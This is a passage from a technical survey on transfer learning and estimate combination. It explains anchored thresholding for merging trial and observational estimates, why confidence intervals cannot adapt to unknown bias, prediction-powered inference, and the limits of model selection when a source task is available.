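### Estimates can adapt, but intervals cannot

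PPI can measure the model's average error because it uses cases with both predictions and true outputs. A learner often has only two separate estimates. For example, a small randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of a drug's effect, while a large set of insurance records gives a precise estimate that may be biased because the patients who took the drug differ from those who did not.

Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, first consider an oracle that knows an upper limit on the bias of the observational estimate. If the limit is above the standard error of the trial estimate, the oracle uses only the trial. Otherwise, it pools the two estimates as if there were no bias. Its expected squared error is at most the variance of the pooled estimate plus the smaller of the trial estimate's variance and the squared limit.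 No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Their own method, anchored thresholding, doesn't need to know the limit. It works much like the soft thresholding rule for the newspaper estimates.

1. Subtract the records' estimate from the trial's.
2. Shrink this difference towards zero by λ standard errors, or set it to zero if it is smaller than that.
3. Add what remains to the records' estimate.
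4. Average the result with the trial's estimate, using weights based on the variances.

In one trial, a diabetes drug reduced the rate of serious cardiovascular events by 1.63 percentage points (standard error 0.81). The corresponding insurance records gave a reduction of 0.12 points (standard error 0.06). The method shrank the difference of 1.51 points to about 0.30, for a final estimate of 0.43. The true effect is unknown, so this example can't show whether the method was right to rely so heavily on the records.

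Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error is at most a constant times λ² times the oracle's rate. They recommend letting λ grow with the square root of log n, where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. The squared error then matches the oracle's rate up to a logarithmic factor.

That factor can increase error considerably in practice. In one set of simulations with about 250 trial patients and 10,000 records, the mean squared errors relative to the oracle's were as follows.

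| Strength of hidden bias | Trial only | Records only | Anchored thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.9 | 2.3 |

The method gets most of the benefit of unbiased records and avoids the very large errors in the third column. But when the bias is strong, its error is more than twice that of the trial alone, because the estimate stays about λ standard errors from the trial's. This gives a relative error of roughly 1 + λ². Here λ is about 1.17, so the relative error is about 2.4. With 10,000 trial patients and far more records, the same rule gives a λ of about 1.5 and a relative error of 3.3. The error relative to the trial's therefore grows slowly with the sample size, even though the method's rate is almost optimal.

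A confidence interval can't adapt even this well. Chen and colleagues consider intervals that must contain the true effect with, say, 95 per cent probability for every bias up to some limit. They prove that such an interval must be long on average even when the actual bias is zero. If the limit is at least the trial's standard error, the interval can be at most a constant factor shorter than the trial's own, however many records there are.

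The test for a single mean shows why. Suppose the source guess has no sampling error, and the learner reports it as certain whenever the test does not reject it. If the guess is off by half a standard error, the test keeps it in 92 per cent of samples. In those samples the reported interval is a single wrong number, so the interval contains the true mean at most 8 per cent of the time. A valid interval has to allow for source errors that the target data cannot detect, and those errors are about as large as the target's standard error.

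Armstrong and colleagues reach the same conclusion and examine some compromises. In the newspaper example, an interval chosen by the usual test can have coverage as low as 67 per cent. An interval centred on the soft-thresholding estimate has coverage between 93 and 98 per cent, depending on the bias. This gives a better estimate with coverage close to the nominal level, but the interval is as wide as the robust one.

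Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can give intervals that are valid in large samples and much shorter than those from labels alone. Each of its labelled examples pairs a prediction with an output, so the examples can be used to estimate the average error of the predictions. When predictions and outputs are highly correlated, this estimate is much more precise than an estimate of the average output from the same examples. PPI doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the separate trial and records have no such pairing.

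Later work on combining estimates has a similar restriction. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) averages several estimates of one effect, giving less weight to precision when the estimates disagree. Its main confidence interval for the effect is valid only if every estimate has the right target. Otherwise, it offers an interval for what a further method of the same kind would estimate, rather than for the effect itself.

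### When the learner must also choose a model class

Protecting a learner from a bad source can also lose most of the benefit of a good one. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) studies a learner that has labelled examples from both the source and target tasks and must choose among nested classes of classifiers, such as networks of increasing width.

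How well the source transfers depends on the class of classifiers, through the target error of the class's best source classifier and a transfer exponent ρ. If a classifier's source error is ε higher than the best source classifier's, its target error is at most about ε^(1/ρ) higher than the best source classifier's. With ρ = 1 the two excess errors are similar, but with ρ = 2 an excess of 0.0001 on the source can become 0.01 on the target. Hanneke and colleagues show that as a simple two-layer network gets wider, ρ can increase while the fit improves, so neither the narrowest nor the widest network is always best for transfer.

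The method first finds a good source classifier and a good target-only classifier. It then compares them on a second sample of target examples and keeps the source classifier unless the target-only one does significantly better. Up to logarithmic factors, its rate is never slower than choosing a class with the target data alone. It is also as fast as transfer within the smallest class that contains the best source classifier. A different class might transfer much better, so an oracle that knew which class to use could learn faster.

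No learner can always match this oracle. The proof uses a small construction with two narrow regions of inputs, one on the left and one on the right.

- The smaller class contains two classifiers that differ only in the right region.
- The larger class adds two more that differ from each other only in the left region.
- Both regions are so rare in the source that its examples probably miss them, so the learner can't tell which classifier in each pair is right.
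- In the target, one region is much more common than the other, but both are still too rare to show up among the few target examples.

An oracle that knows which region is rarer in the target chooses from the class whose two classifiers differ only in that region, so a wrong choice adds little target error. A learner without this knowledge sees the same data whichever region is rarer, and in some of these cases it must incur the larger error, that of a wrong choice in the more common region, with a fixed probability. The result holds even if the learner may return a classifier outside both classes.

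For example, suppose there are a million source examples and 100 target examples, and the two classes have transfer exponents of 1 and 2. Ignoring constants, the oracle's error is 0.000001, the best guaranteed error without the oracle's knowledge is 0.001, and the target-only error is 0.01. The learner still gains from the source, but its guaranteed error is a thousand times the oracle's. A hold-out test would not help, because 100 examples are too few to detect differences in error as small as 0.001.

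The construction is artificial, so it doesn't show how often such a gap occurs in real networks. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether reasonable assumptions about the classes would make the gap smaller.

### What the guarantees require

A claim of protection can be about a rate, about a constant that bounds the ratio of the learner's error to the comparison method's, or about the interval that the learner reports. The table below lists what the main guarantees require and what they provide. It includes hold-out selection by Lin and Li and the REFINE network by Xu and colleagues, both from earlier sections. The VC dimension in the last row measures how flexibly a class can label inputs.

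| Method | Target labels | Limits on the class or data | Separate validation labels | Compared with | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out selection | Needed | Bounded squared error | Needed | Best candidate, including a target-only model fitted to part of the data | Error within a stated added term |
| REFINE | Needed | Smooth target function, bounded source features, large enough encoder | Not needed | Training from scratch | Rate |
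| Estimated weight for one mean | Needed | Unbiased target estimate, independent source | Not needed | Target-only estimate | Constant of at most 2.25 |
| PPI++ | Needed, with unlabelled inputs | Model fitted to other data, same input distribution | Not needed | Labels alone | Variance and interval, in large samples |
| Cross-fitted PPI++, as analysed by Mani and colleagues | Needed, with unlimited unlabelled inputs | Finite fourth moments | Each half of the labels sets the weight for the other | Labels alone | Exact variance, lower only if the correlation is high enough |
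| Anchored thresholding | Needed, as an unbiased estimate | Both estimates approximately normal | Not needed | Oracle told a limit on the bias | Rate, up to logarithms, and no adaptive interval |
| Class selection by Hanneke and colleagues | Needed for the fallback | Nested classes of known VC dimension | Needed | Target-only selection, and transfer within the source's best class | Rate, up to logarithms |
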